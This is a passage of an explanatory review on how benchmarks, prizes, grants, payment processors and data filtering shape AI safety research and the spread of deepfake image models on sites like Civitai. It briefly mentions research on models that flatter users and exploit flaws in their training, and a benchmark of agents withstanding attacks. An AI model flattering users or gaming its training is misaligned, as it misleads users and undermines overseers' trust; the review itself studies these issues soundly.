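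Stanford HAI points out that developers run internal tests and red-teaming exercises, which they rarely describe in terms of shared benchmarks, so neither count shows that they neglect safety testing. But outsiders can't use a private test to compare companies, so a good result on it is unlikely to win customers from a competitor.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined a wider range of topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. They read 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers said that information only they could provide, such as where the data came from, got low priority unless it helped with product adoption or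 legal compliance. This is unusually direct evidence that incentives affect disclosure, although it comes from what people said about their own companies and doesn't show that the incentives changed any model. (Some members of the research coalition had also worked on models in the study.)

A safety score tells readers more when the developer publishes results for the model both with and without safeguards. Suppose a model complies with 80% of dangerous requests without safeguards and 5% with them. The 75-point difference shows what the safeguards achieved, and the 80% shows what might return if someone removed them. Readers can't learn either from the 5% alone. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, companies rarely tested both versions. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards. Anthropic reported whether its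 models had crossed certain capability thresholds, but not how they performed with safeguards. OpenAI's report on its o1 model was more comprehensive, while DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of either kind of test. The paper dates from March 2025, and later releases may be better.

Readers also struggle to check the numbers that developers do publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the settings that control how the model generates text. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders gave 16.6% of these details and developers gave none. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations reported a score for the same pair,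 their figures differed by more than 5% about half the time. A developer who exaggerates a score therefore runs little risk that anyone will notice, which weakens the benchmark as a reward for honest work.

### Prizes for building better benchmarks

A funder can pay researchers to build better benchmarks if the existing ones reward the wrong things. In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety opened the SafeBench competition, with $250,000 in prizes from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Researchers had 11 months to submit benchmarks for robustness, monitoring, alignment or safety applications. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reports that nearly a hundred entries arrived. Three won $50,000 each, and five shared the remaining $100,000. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress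 on it would be, and how easily others could evaluate the measurements.

These criteria address some of the faults described above. A judge who asks what progress on a benchmark would lead to may reject one that larger models will do well on anyway. But the organisers paid for finished benchmarks, so a researcher could collect the prize even if no developer ever ran the test.

The number of entries doesn't show how many benchmarks the competition caused people to build. One first prize went to AgentDojo, which tests whether agents can withstand attacks while still doing their work. Its makers at Invariant Labs and the university ETH Zurich had released it in 2024 and presented it at a leading conference before they won. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* reports that another first prize went to Cybench, a test of hacking skill built at Stanford.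 Cybench also dates from 2024. The prospect of a prize may have encouraged both teams, or they may have entered work they would have done anyway.

Both benchmarks have since found some use. Wang and colleagues included AgentDojo in their audit, though they obtained results for only five models, and Cybench is among the nine benchmarks in the *AI Index* table. This use does not show that the prize made a difference, since good benchmarks tend to win prizes and attract users, or that any developer trained a model differently. Comparing the winners with entries that narrowly lost could show whether the prize led more developers to report a benchmark. Researchers would also need to know whether any company delayed a release or retrained a model because of a result to learn whether the prize affected what developers built, and that information is usually private.

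## What grants do to the direction of research

Unlike a prize, a grant pays for work that a researcher has only promised to do, so it can influence a project before the researcher has decided what to build. Whether it does depends on what the researcher would have done without the money. Economists have studied this question most carefully in medicine and energy.

### The price of moving a medical scientist

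The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund more biomedical research than any other organisation. They let scientists propose their own subjects, but they also offer targeted grants only for work on subjects they have chosen, such as brain tumours in children. They typically distribute $2 million to $3 million in total through each call for proposals.

Comparing scientists who win grants with those who don't would normally exaggerate a grant's effect, because better scientists win more grants. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) gets around this problem by using the way the NIH allocates money. Panels organized by scientific field grade the proposals, but the money comes from separate institutes for cancer, mental health and so on, each with its own budget. One of two equally good proposals can therefore miss out because its institute has less to spend that year. Which applicant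 gets the grant is then closer to chance, so comparing the two gives a better estimate of the grant's effect.

Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. According to Myers's own account of the work, both differences faded after four to five years, perhaps because the grants had run out. The comparison may understate the effect of targeted calls, because some losers probably pursued the subject anyway. They had also written a proposal on it, and the NIH let them revise it and enter it in an open competition. The comparison counts a scientist who changed plans after reading the call, and then lost, as someone the grant did not reach.

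Measuring closeness takes some mathematics. Myers used an algorithm that scores two documents by adding up, over every topic they might share,

(weight of the topic in the first) × (weight of the topic in the second).

Each weight is the topic's prominence in the document divided by the square root of the topic's frequency in the whole literature. Multiplying two papers' weights for the same topic therefore divides by the frequency itself. A shared topic with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 adds a hundred times as much to the papers' score as an equally prominent one with a frequency of 1 in 100.

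Myers then worked out how much money it would take to get a scientist to change subject. For each funding call, he knew the sum on offer, who applied, and how close the subject was to each scientist's earlier papers. If scientists who work far from the subject apply only when the sum is large, he could infer from the applications how much money makes up for a given distance. He also allowed for rivals, since every extra applicant lowers the others' chances. He estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to accept a 30% change of subject, which is more than any common NIH grant and more than the whole budget of a typical call. Scientists in the data often make changes of this size, so the figure is probably best read as the amount needed for a change that the scientist has no other reason to make.

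Scientists need much more grant money to make even a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be very similar work, while testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about as distant as the average scientist's next project. The virologist would need to expect about four times as much grant money to prefer the second project. The summary of an early version of the paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the difference at an extra $1 million a year. Scientists need the extra money partly for equipment, single pieces of which often cost over $100,000, and partly to make up for years of specialised training that lose their value in a new field.

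Scientists therefore mostly apply for grants in areas where they already work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the amount of money on offer affects their decisions much less than how close the subject is to their existing work. A targeted call resembles a subsidy that goes largely to people who needed little persuasion, although it may still let them do more of the work. Myers also found that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

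### Energy grants that recruit newcomers

Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, studied whether grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) changed what clean energy researchers worked on. They matched scientists who received grants with comparable scientists and used text analysis to track both groups' publications. After the grants, the funded scientists' work moved closer to the subject of the grant than their matches' work did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that tries to attract scientists from outside the field, and smaller for general NSF calls.

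A matched comparison is weaker evidence than Myers's, because researchers can match scientists only on what they can observe. Suppose two chemists have similar records, but one has privately decided to work on batteries. That chemist is more likely to apply for a battery grant, and would have published on batteries without it. ARPA-E may attract many people who were about to switch anyway. Newcomers also have more room to shift toward a funded topic than scientists who already study it. Still, two studies with different weaknesses both found that targeted money changes what scientists publish, and the energy study suggests that a funder can recruit newcomers if it tries.

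The Sloan Foundation, which funded research by Popp and his colleague Daniel Acuna, wanted to know whether established scientists who take up a new subject neglect their old one. A grant's effect on AI safety depends partly on the work it draws people away from. A grant for testing chatbots does less good than it seems to if it draws someone away from work against abusive images, and more if that person would otherwise have made models better at hacking.

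### How much of this applies to AI

The tendency to apply for familiar work should hold for AI researchers too. A call for safety datasets will probably draw mostly people who already build datasets or study safety, so a funder who wants other applicants will have to look for them. The $4 million figure is much less likely to apply to AI. An AI researcher who changes subject can often keep the same computers and code, whereas a biologist may need a new laboratory. But AI companies can offer the same researchers high salaries and far more computing power than a grant would buy, and medical scientists seldom have such a strong incentive to leave public research.

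The text measures would also be less reliable for AI grants. A medical paper names a disease or an organism, and its author can't easily pretend to have studied another. Someone who makes language models more accurate can make a paper seem closer to a funding call for safety research by rewriting the introduction. An algorithm that compares topics might record this as a change of direction when it is closer to safetywashing. A study of AI grants would therefore have to examine the experiments and datasets as well as the text.

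The length of a grant may matter as much as its subject. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a representative sample of American academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks in their research. Longer and larger grants both made academics less concerned with speed, which suggests that they race partly to win the next grant. Because the grants were hypothetical, these results are closer to stated intentions than to observed changes in research. But if real grants have the same effects, a series of short safety grants could encourage some of the haste that safety funders worry about elsewhere.

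### Money that waits for an ethics review

Stanford University has tried conditional grants, which are paid only after the applicant has met a requirement. Ethics boards at American universities protect people who take part in research, and federal rules direct the boards to disregard the long-range effects of applying the findings. A project that trains a model on existing data can therefore escape review altogether. Since 2020, applicants for grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) have also had to go through an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who designed and ran the review, describe its first year in *ESR* (2021).

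Applicants write a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also say what they will do about those risks, because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely. HAI first selects proposals to fund based on their merits. At least two professors then read each of these, one from the project's broad field and one with a different background, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the proposals its members are most worried about. It recommends some projects immediately and asks the other applicants for a reply, which can lead to further discussion by email or in person. HAI releases the money when the process is complete. The panel can advise against a grant, but HAI makes the final decision.

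In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the 35 small projects, reviewers raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. Their most common new concern was harm to particular groups of people, followed by misuse and by failure to involve the people the technology would affect. Reviewers suggested specific remedies for only six projects.

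One large project planned AI tutors for schools. The reviewers asked what would make the system help teachers instead of replacing them, and whose data it would learn from. They also pointed out that a program rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those about to drop out. In response, the team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the system with diverse groups, and consult experts on equality in education. Although these were only promises, they concerned the system's data and design, so they came closer to what developers build than a code of ethics does.

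Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the small projects, and researchers from 23 of the 35 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. If it had influenced none of those who didn't reply, the share would be about 38%. In interviews with 16 researchers, four could name something concrete they had changed. One of these had made privacy the main question of a project that had begun as research on buildings and well-being. Six others expected the review to shape work that had barely started. Five saw no effect, and the last had already collected the data the reviewers objected to.

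Part of the effect may have come from teams knowing that a panel would read what they wrote. One engineer said that the team had set aside two hours to think of harmful uses because it did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. Norms are supposed to work through this kind of concern about other people's judgment, which was missing from the questionnaire in which the ACM's code of ethics made no difference.

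None of this measures the review's additional effect, because Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group of unreviewed projects and did not record applicants' attitudes beforehand. They acknowledge the missing baseline, and that a few people had applied because of the review and so were probably already interested in ethics. Researchers may also be polite about a process their funding depends on, even though the interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding programme. A fairer test would send the panel's comments to a random half of the low-risk projects before work began and to the rest a year later. Outsiders who did not know which projects had received the comments first could then compare the designs.

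The review has since grown to cover over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a letter from the people who run it. Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of HAI's projects, second only to bias. In one case, researchers wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while writing their statement that someone could use the same model to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The reviewers wanted more, so the researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for help. The panel then began to develop a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. The grant condition made this team think harder about a dangerous model. However, the letter was written to persuade the NSF to adopt similar questions, and it gives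 figures for risks and proposals but not for how many projects changed their designs.

The incentive is also weak because a researcher meets the condition by completing the process, and one who dislikes the panel's advice can seek funding elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues mention this option in reply to the worry that the review threatens academic freedom, but it also means that the review has the least influence over the researchers who most need it.

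### What safety grants have bought

Funders now target AI safety research. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project to pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its first round drew over 800 applications from 42 countries and led to 60 grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. New partners raised the total available from over £15 million to £27 million. If the first 60 projects received all of it, they would average £450,000 each. There will be a second round. Governments, foundations and AI companies contributed. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, separate from whatever it spends on safety internally.

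Some grants bring in researchers who are new to the field, as ARPA-E's do. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will apply the theory of rules and incentives to controlling AI, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will study a way to make the results of training more predictable. These researchers can apply their existing methods to a new problem, which may be easier than changing laboratories is for a biologist. A third project is closer to an actual system. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI that tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it.

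The number of applications shows that researchers want the money, but not what they would have done without it. The number of entries for a benchmark prize has the same limitation. The selection process did create a useful comparison group, because the institute shortlisted 101 proposals, helped the applicants improve them, and then rejected 41. If someone followed all 101 for five years, comparing the funded applicants with the rejected ones would give a reasonable first estimate of how much the grants changed what researchers did.

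The evaluators of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, an earlier programme, had much less to work with. The initiative awarded about $23 million to 39 organisations between 2017 and 2022. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, of the consultancy Caribou Digital, reviewed over 200 documents, surveyed the grantees and held 30 interviews. They counted more than 250 publications and over a dozen products. One grantee in four linked its work to an explicit change in policy or practice. These changes include better information on Twitter, Pinterest, Google and Facebook, assessments of bias at Amazon and the bank HSBC, and a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts. Seven grantees, which had received 6% of the money, reported no effect beyond the work itself.

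These claims come from the people who received the grants. Pinterest might have improved its information under pressure from journalists or advertisers, and Massachusetts had other campaigners. The claims are hard to test because of how the initiative chose its grantees. About 62% of the money went to the two institutions that ran it, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, and most of the rest went to organisations that the director and those two institutions knew. Only 3% went through an open competition. This was quick, as the founders intended, but it left hardly any rejected applicants to compare with the grantees. The evaluators also had to reconstruct afterwards how the initiative was supposed to achieve its aims. They advise funders to decide at the start how they will measure success, which would have cost little in a programme of this size.

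### What companies study when nobody outside pays them

Grants matter most for subjects that companies would otherwise neglect. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to find those subjects in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities. They identified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, and used a language model to sort them by subject. They divided credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

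By this count, 16% of companies' published research was on safety, compared with 12% of universities'. Companies' most cited safety work concerned alignment and testing, while universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for words connected with harms that appear once people use a model, and found them in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. They conclude that companies severely neglect these harms.

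Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives a more mixed picture.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Audits, standards and model cards | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
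| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Companies published proportionally less than universities on medicine and misinformation, but about twice as much on factual and coding errors, which annoy paying customers. This is consistent with commercial incentives steering research. But universities, which don't sell chatbots, paid just as little attention to persuasion and addiction, so commercial incentives can't fully explain why those topics were neglected. Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy that emphasises unlikely catastrophes over present harms, but they don't test either explanation.

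The counts may also understate what companies know. A search of titles and abstracts misses papers that don't use the search terms, and the dataset excludes system cards, where companies publish some of their tests. Google DeepMind may also have begun to withhold research for competitive reasons. A company that has studied persuasion at length could therefore appear in the table to have ignored it.

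Outside funders can pay a university to study what companies neglect, but research on how chatbots affect people also requires records of real conversations, which the companies hold and have legal reasons to keep private. Strauss and colleagues propose graded access for approved researchers and auditors, with some protection from lawsuits for companies that take part. Without such access, a larger grant may mostly fund more laboratory tests, the area that already has the most research.

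### Do funders buy agreeable findings?

If companies help fund safety research, critics may suspect them of paying for conclusions. Energy research offers some support for this suspicion. Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp analysed over a million sentences in reports by 26 university energy centres, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas*. Papp told Gizmodo that centres with fossil-fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while centres less dependent on the industry preferred renewables.

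Gas companies would have good reason to fund centres that already favoured gas, so the pattern does not show that money changed anyone's mind. Myers's results make this explanation more plausible, because they show that it takes a great deal of money to move a scientist even to a neighbouring subject. But they don't settle the matter, since changing the tone of a report is much cheaper than changing fields and requires no new equipment.

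Funders' choices about whom to support can distort a literature even if every researcher is honest. Grant winners publish more than equally good applicants who are turned down, so a company that funds only people who consider its models safe will increase the number of papers that reach this conclusion. The same applies to funders who are hostile to companies. Strauss and colleagues received money from foundations including the Omidyar Network, and Tim O'Reilly, a member of the group, had already argued that financial incentives cause most of the harm from technology. Their conclusion agrees with that view, but that view may also be why they chose the question.

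Company-funded research sometimes produces unflattering results. Anthropic's researchers have published work on models that flatter users and models that exploit flaws in their training, and its experiment on filtering weapons knowledge found only a small effect. But a company can avoid an awkward question more easily than it can falsify an answer, and readers can't see which studies were never proposed. In the Alignment Project, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, which somewhat separates the sponsors from decisions about awards. Sponsors might still influence which problems a programme prioritises, and publishing a list of rejected subjects would help outsiders judge this.

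### From a paper to a product

Developers are most likely to use research in their products when it also helps the products sell. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. Training a model on people's preferences makes it more pleasant to use as well as less harmful, so developers may adopt a method like this without any incentive beyond the grant that funded it. A method that only adds to the developer's costs may go unused even if it succeeds in every experiment.

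Grantees of the ethics initiative found people in companies harder to reach than officials, and less willing to say that outside research had been useful to them. They also told Etulain and colleagues that effects on companies may be underreported. But companies that had ignored the research would also have no effects to report, and a funder can't tell whether research was used or ignored without access to the companies' decisions.

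A team seeking one of Stanford's small grants wanted to develop a noninvasive way to detect stress at work, and recognised that employers or governments could use it for surveillance. The reviewers asked for specific protections in the design. The team explained how it would protect the data in its own study, but not what should happen once somebody sold the sensor. In the end it promised to describe the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper it published. That promise does not bind companies that copy the sensor, so they can leave the features out.

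Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before giving their researchers something they compete for, such as new staff. Requiring the review for computing power would be more effective, because nobody can train a large model without it. But the managers who want the product would then also decide how strict the review should be.

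## What open model and dataset platforms show

Most decisions inside a company leave no public record, but on sites where anyone can publish a model or dataset, outsiders can see what people build, how often others download it and sometimes what they pay for it. They can also compare a site before and after a rule change. Most of this evidence comes from Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets of every kind, and Civitai, which specialises in image and video generators.

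Download counts may include repeat downloads by the same person and downloads by automated programs, and outsiders can't see what happens to a file afterwards. Researchers also miss models that people share privately.

### Paid requests on Civitai

Civitai opened in November 2022 and had about 3 million registered users two years later. In autumn 2023 it introduced "bounties", which let a user describe a model or image and offer a reward in Buzz, a virtual currency that cost a dollar per thousand. Other users competed to supply it, and the requester could reward one or more of them. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected the 4,847 publicly listed requests from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. Requesters had paid a reward for 84% of them.

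The largest group of requests (2,936) was for LoRAs, which are add-on files for existing models. Another 1,450 were for images. A LoRA has more lasting effects than an image because its maker can publish it, and anyone who downloads it can produce as many images as they like.

Most requesters attached example images, which Civitai rates on a scale from PG to XXX. Ghosh and colleagues first counted a request as adult if any of its images was rated R or above, which made 43% of requests adult. Some requests describe things their images don't show, so the researchers then used a language model, GPT-4.1, to sort the remaining 2,752 requests into themes based on their text and images. This raised the adult share to 48%.

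The figure depends heavily on what counts as adult content, because Civitai's R rating covers partial nudity and graphic violence as well as sex. For comparison, the researchers tried OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 31% of the requests that had images, and some of those for violence. By their own measure, adult requests grew steadily and passed half of the weekly total in September 2024.

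Real people were the subject of 323 requests, or 7%. A human checked each one that GPT-4.1 had identified. Women were the targets of 290 and men of 32, and actors were the largest group. Only 24 were openly adult, but this is probably an undercount, because GPT-4.1 refuses to process very explicit images and the researchers therefore searched adult-rated requests by text alone. A LoRA made for an innocent request can also be used later to make sexual images.

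Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people throughout this period. Some request pages, which also offered a reward for the work, displayed a notice that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were allowed and gave the person depicted a way to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-adult requests for real people but only 58.3% of the adult ones (14 out of 24). The numbers are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The notice was therefore missing more often from the requests that most clearly broke Civitai's rules. Ghosh and colleagues did not test whether it changed what anyone submitted.

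Other users occasionally enforced a norm. When some questioned the ethics of one request, the poster replied that the photographs were of their own wife. Nobody on the site could check this, and a wife who had not agreed would have had no way to know about the request.

### Whether payment created the demand

People were making models of celebrities nearly a year before Civitai let users offer bounties for them. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times by about the end of 2024. Nearly all of these models were realistic likenesses of identifiable people, but not all of those people were famous. One had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues also examined a smaller set of popular models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, and found that 96%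 of the deepfake models depicted women.

Even if every one of the 323 requests for real people had led to a published model, they would account for less than 1% of this total. Tips were also a weak incentive, as the celebrity models had earned their makers about $1,500 in Buzz altogether, or roughly four cents per model. Most makers must have had other reasons, such as curiosity, wanting to use the model themselves, status among other users or money from elsewhere.

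*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied eight sites and found that makers of harmful models often link to pages elsewhere that sell images, better versions of a model or training to order. One group of 668 models, mostly of fictional characters and pornography, led customers to a price list of 649 characters and art styles and to a record of 914 completed commissions. When makers begin work only after an order, paying customers decide what gets built.

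New technology also had an effect that payment can't explain. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a higher-quality open-weight image generator. By December 2024 users were uploading almost 2,400 celebrity models a month, and 44% of the new Flux LoRAs from that month that Hawkins and colleagues examined depicted real people.

Most of the demand probably existed before payment was offered, since a requester wants the model before offering money for it, but payment may have created some of the supply. Many volunteers will make a model of a film star, while a model of somebody's neighbour may exist only because one person paid for it. When the bounties began, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one for a private person with little public presence online. A small reward can also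 have large effects, because the average celebrity model was downloaded over 430 times.

The 14% of requests that expired allow a rough test of how much difference the rewards made. If models of the people in those requests usually appeared anyway, the rewards changed little. Nobody has published this comparison, and the expired requests may have been unusually difficult or unpopular.

### What changed when payment companies objected

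Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that OctoML, which ran Civitai's image generation, stopped working with the site days after 404 Media revealed that users were making images that might count as child pornography. In 2025, card payment processors also put pressure on Civitai, and the site changed its rules much more than it had before.

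The first new rules came in April, when Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai also stopped makers of models of real people from earning money from them and made those models harder to find, but did not yet ban them. It at first treated some material about fictional people more strictly than deepfakes of real people, so the payment companies' concerns evidently did not closely match the amount of harm.

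These changes did not satisfy the card processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) announced that users would soon be unable to buy Buzz or start memberships by card. The company said it could not restore the old rules because other processors required the new ones before they would begin discussions. The card processor withdrew on 22 May, a day early. On the same day, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) banned all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. Civitai called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners".

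Civitai also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them on request. It cannot fully explain the ban, which also covers pictures of a fully clothed actor. The timing suggests that payments were the immediate cause, since Civitai said it had to finish the removal that week to prepare for the new partners. But the payment companies may themselves have been worried about the law. Attorneys general of 47 American states wrote to card and payment companies in 2025 asking them to refuse sellers of deepfake tools, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

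*From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai's own account of its moderation that year, describes what the money bought. The company had adopted software that let staff change its image-scanning rules in hours instead of weeks, and users were submitting millions of ratings a month. In October it launched Civitai Green, a service that takes ordinary card payments through the processor Stripe, which it credits to its moderation. Civitai had regarded moderation as a cost, but now had a commercial reason to do it well. This is some of the clearest evidence for the steering claim, although it concerns what a site hosts and comes partly from a company with an interest in reassuring its partners.

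Figures from before and after the changes are patchy. 404 Media reported more than 50,000 models of real people on Civitai. The ban should have removed them all, but nobody has published a count of those that remained, and Ghosh and colleagues report that deepfakes still appeared to be on the site when they wrote their paper. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), one user's tally of general activity, found that the number of images published in the first four days of July was 12% below the average for the same days in the previous four months. The tally includes harmless images, and a summer lull could explain the drop.

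Wang and colleagues reported 451 new harmful models on Civitai in April 2025 and 446 in May. These figures are a poor test of the ban on models of real people, partly because it began only on 22 May. They also cover many other models, since the researchers counted a model as harmful if it was advertised for any purpose that at least one large site restricts. Of the harmful models they found on the eight sites, three-quarters were for sexual content, more than a third were for copying protected characters, and only 4% were for real people. The figures probably also leave out models that Civitai had deleted before the researchers searched. However, they suggest that the stricter rules of late April did not quickly stop people from publishing sexual models in general.

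Many of the banned models reappeared elsewhere. Civitai had given uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and users organised to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number Civitai had hosted. Hugging Face also forbids content about people who haven't consented, but it relies largely on users to report violations. Wang and colleagues found 997 harmful models that were no longer on Civitai but were still available through an archive site with no published content rules. The archive itself copies models from other sites, so the migration they describe straight after the April changes may not have involved the models' makers.

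The ban may still have deterred some people with little skill or determination if it made nine-tenths of the models harder to find. But *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that the ban does not affect files people had already downloaded, and these had been downloaded millions of times. Similar sites may also tighten their rules together if they depend on the same payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same kind of pressure.

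*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied the sharing of abusive images rather than models. It counted posts on three forums from November 2024 to September 2025 to see what followed two events within a week of each other in spring 2025: the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, closed after a supplier cut it off. To estimate what would have happened without these events, the study used synthetic control, combining the trends for other kinds of pornography on the same forums into an artificial comparison group.

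Deepfake activity did not fall below this estimate on any of the three forums, and it rose for a long time on all of them. On one, the rise had begun before either event. The study period includes the four months after Civitai's ban, although the study was not about Civitai. A sharp fall in the supply of deepfakes should have been visible on these forums, unless people arriving from MrDeepfakes concealed it. The researchers conclude that closing a large site mainly moved the activity elsewhere.

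### Removing adult images from Stable Diffusion's data

Payment companies pressured Civitai, a site that hosts finished models. The developer of a base model can act earlier by changing what the model learns. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion, the image generator on which many of Civitai's models are based.

Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the company had trained it on LAION-5B, a loosely filtered collection of web images that included a substantial amount of pornography. The release came with terms of use, which nobody could enforce once people had the weights, and a filter for adult images, which users could easily disable. Users soon adapted the model to produce sexual images of real people.

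For version 2.0, released that November, Stability AI trained a new model on data filtered to exclude images with even a fairly low estimated chance of being pornographic. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the company, argued that an open model should not learn from pictures of both children and sex, because users could combine the two. Many users complained angrily that the new model was bad at depicting nudity and human bodies, and at imitating celebrities and living artists. Stability AI had also replaced the part of the model that interprets written prompts, which likely contributed to the problems with celebrities and artists, so the reaction can't be attributed to the filter alone.

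Two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. It explained in its announcement that the original filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the data, in part by removing many ordinary pictures. This made the model worse for legitimate users as well as for those who wanted pornography, since nearly everyone who uses an image generator wants it to draw people.

Users could also keep using the earlier versions, which they had already downloaded and Stability AI could not take back. Hawkins and colleagues report that version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face more than two years after the release of version 2.0. They name it and the later Stable Diffusion XL as the two most popular versions there. Its lack of filtering is only one possible reason for its popularity, since it is also small and has many add-ons. Still, a developer that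 releases an unfiltered model and later a filtered one has to compete with its own earlier model.

OpenAI had handled DALL-E 2 differently a few months before the first Stable Diffusion. It filtered explicit images out of the training data, kept the weights on its own servers, blocked certain requests and suspended suspicious users. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Because OpenAI used all these measures together, the comparison doesn't show how much filtering the data contributed. Filtering alone would probably have achieved less.

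The choice of training data may still matter if most makers of harmful variants depend on a few base models. Kamachee and colleagues found this pattern among video generators in 2025. On Civitai and a related archive, the Wan 2.x family accounted for 62% of search results for adult video models and 41% of results for other video models. Mochi 1, another open model, accounted for less than 1% of the adult results and 14% of the others. These figures don't show whether people chose Wan for its training data, its quality or its ease of use. But they suggest that the decisions of very few developers affect a large share of the variants, at least until somebody releases a better model without a filter.

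### LAION-5B and the afterlife of withdrawn data

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, published LAION-5B in 2022. The dataset consists of captions and web links to nearly 6 billion images, which developers must download themselves. In 2021, Abeba Birhane and colleagues had found pornography and racist material in a smaller LAION dataset. To address this kind of material, LAION gave each link an estimate of how likely the image was to be unsafe and let developers decide what to exclude. Stability AI later used these estimates for its filter.

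In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B dataset included more than 3,000 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Specialist organisations confirmed many of them. LAION took the dataset offline almost immediately. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada. It also made a stricter version without most other adult content, and gave people who held the old dataset a way to clean their copies.

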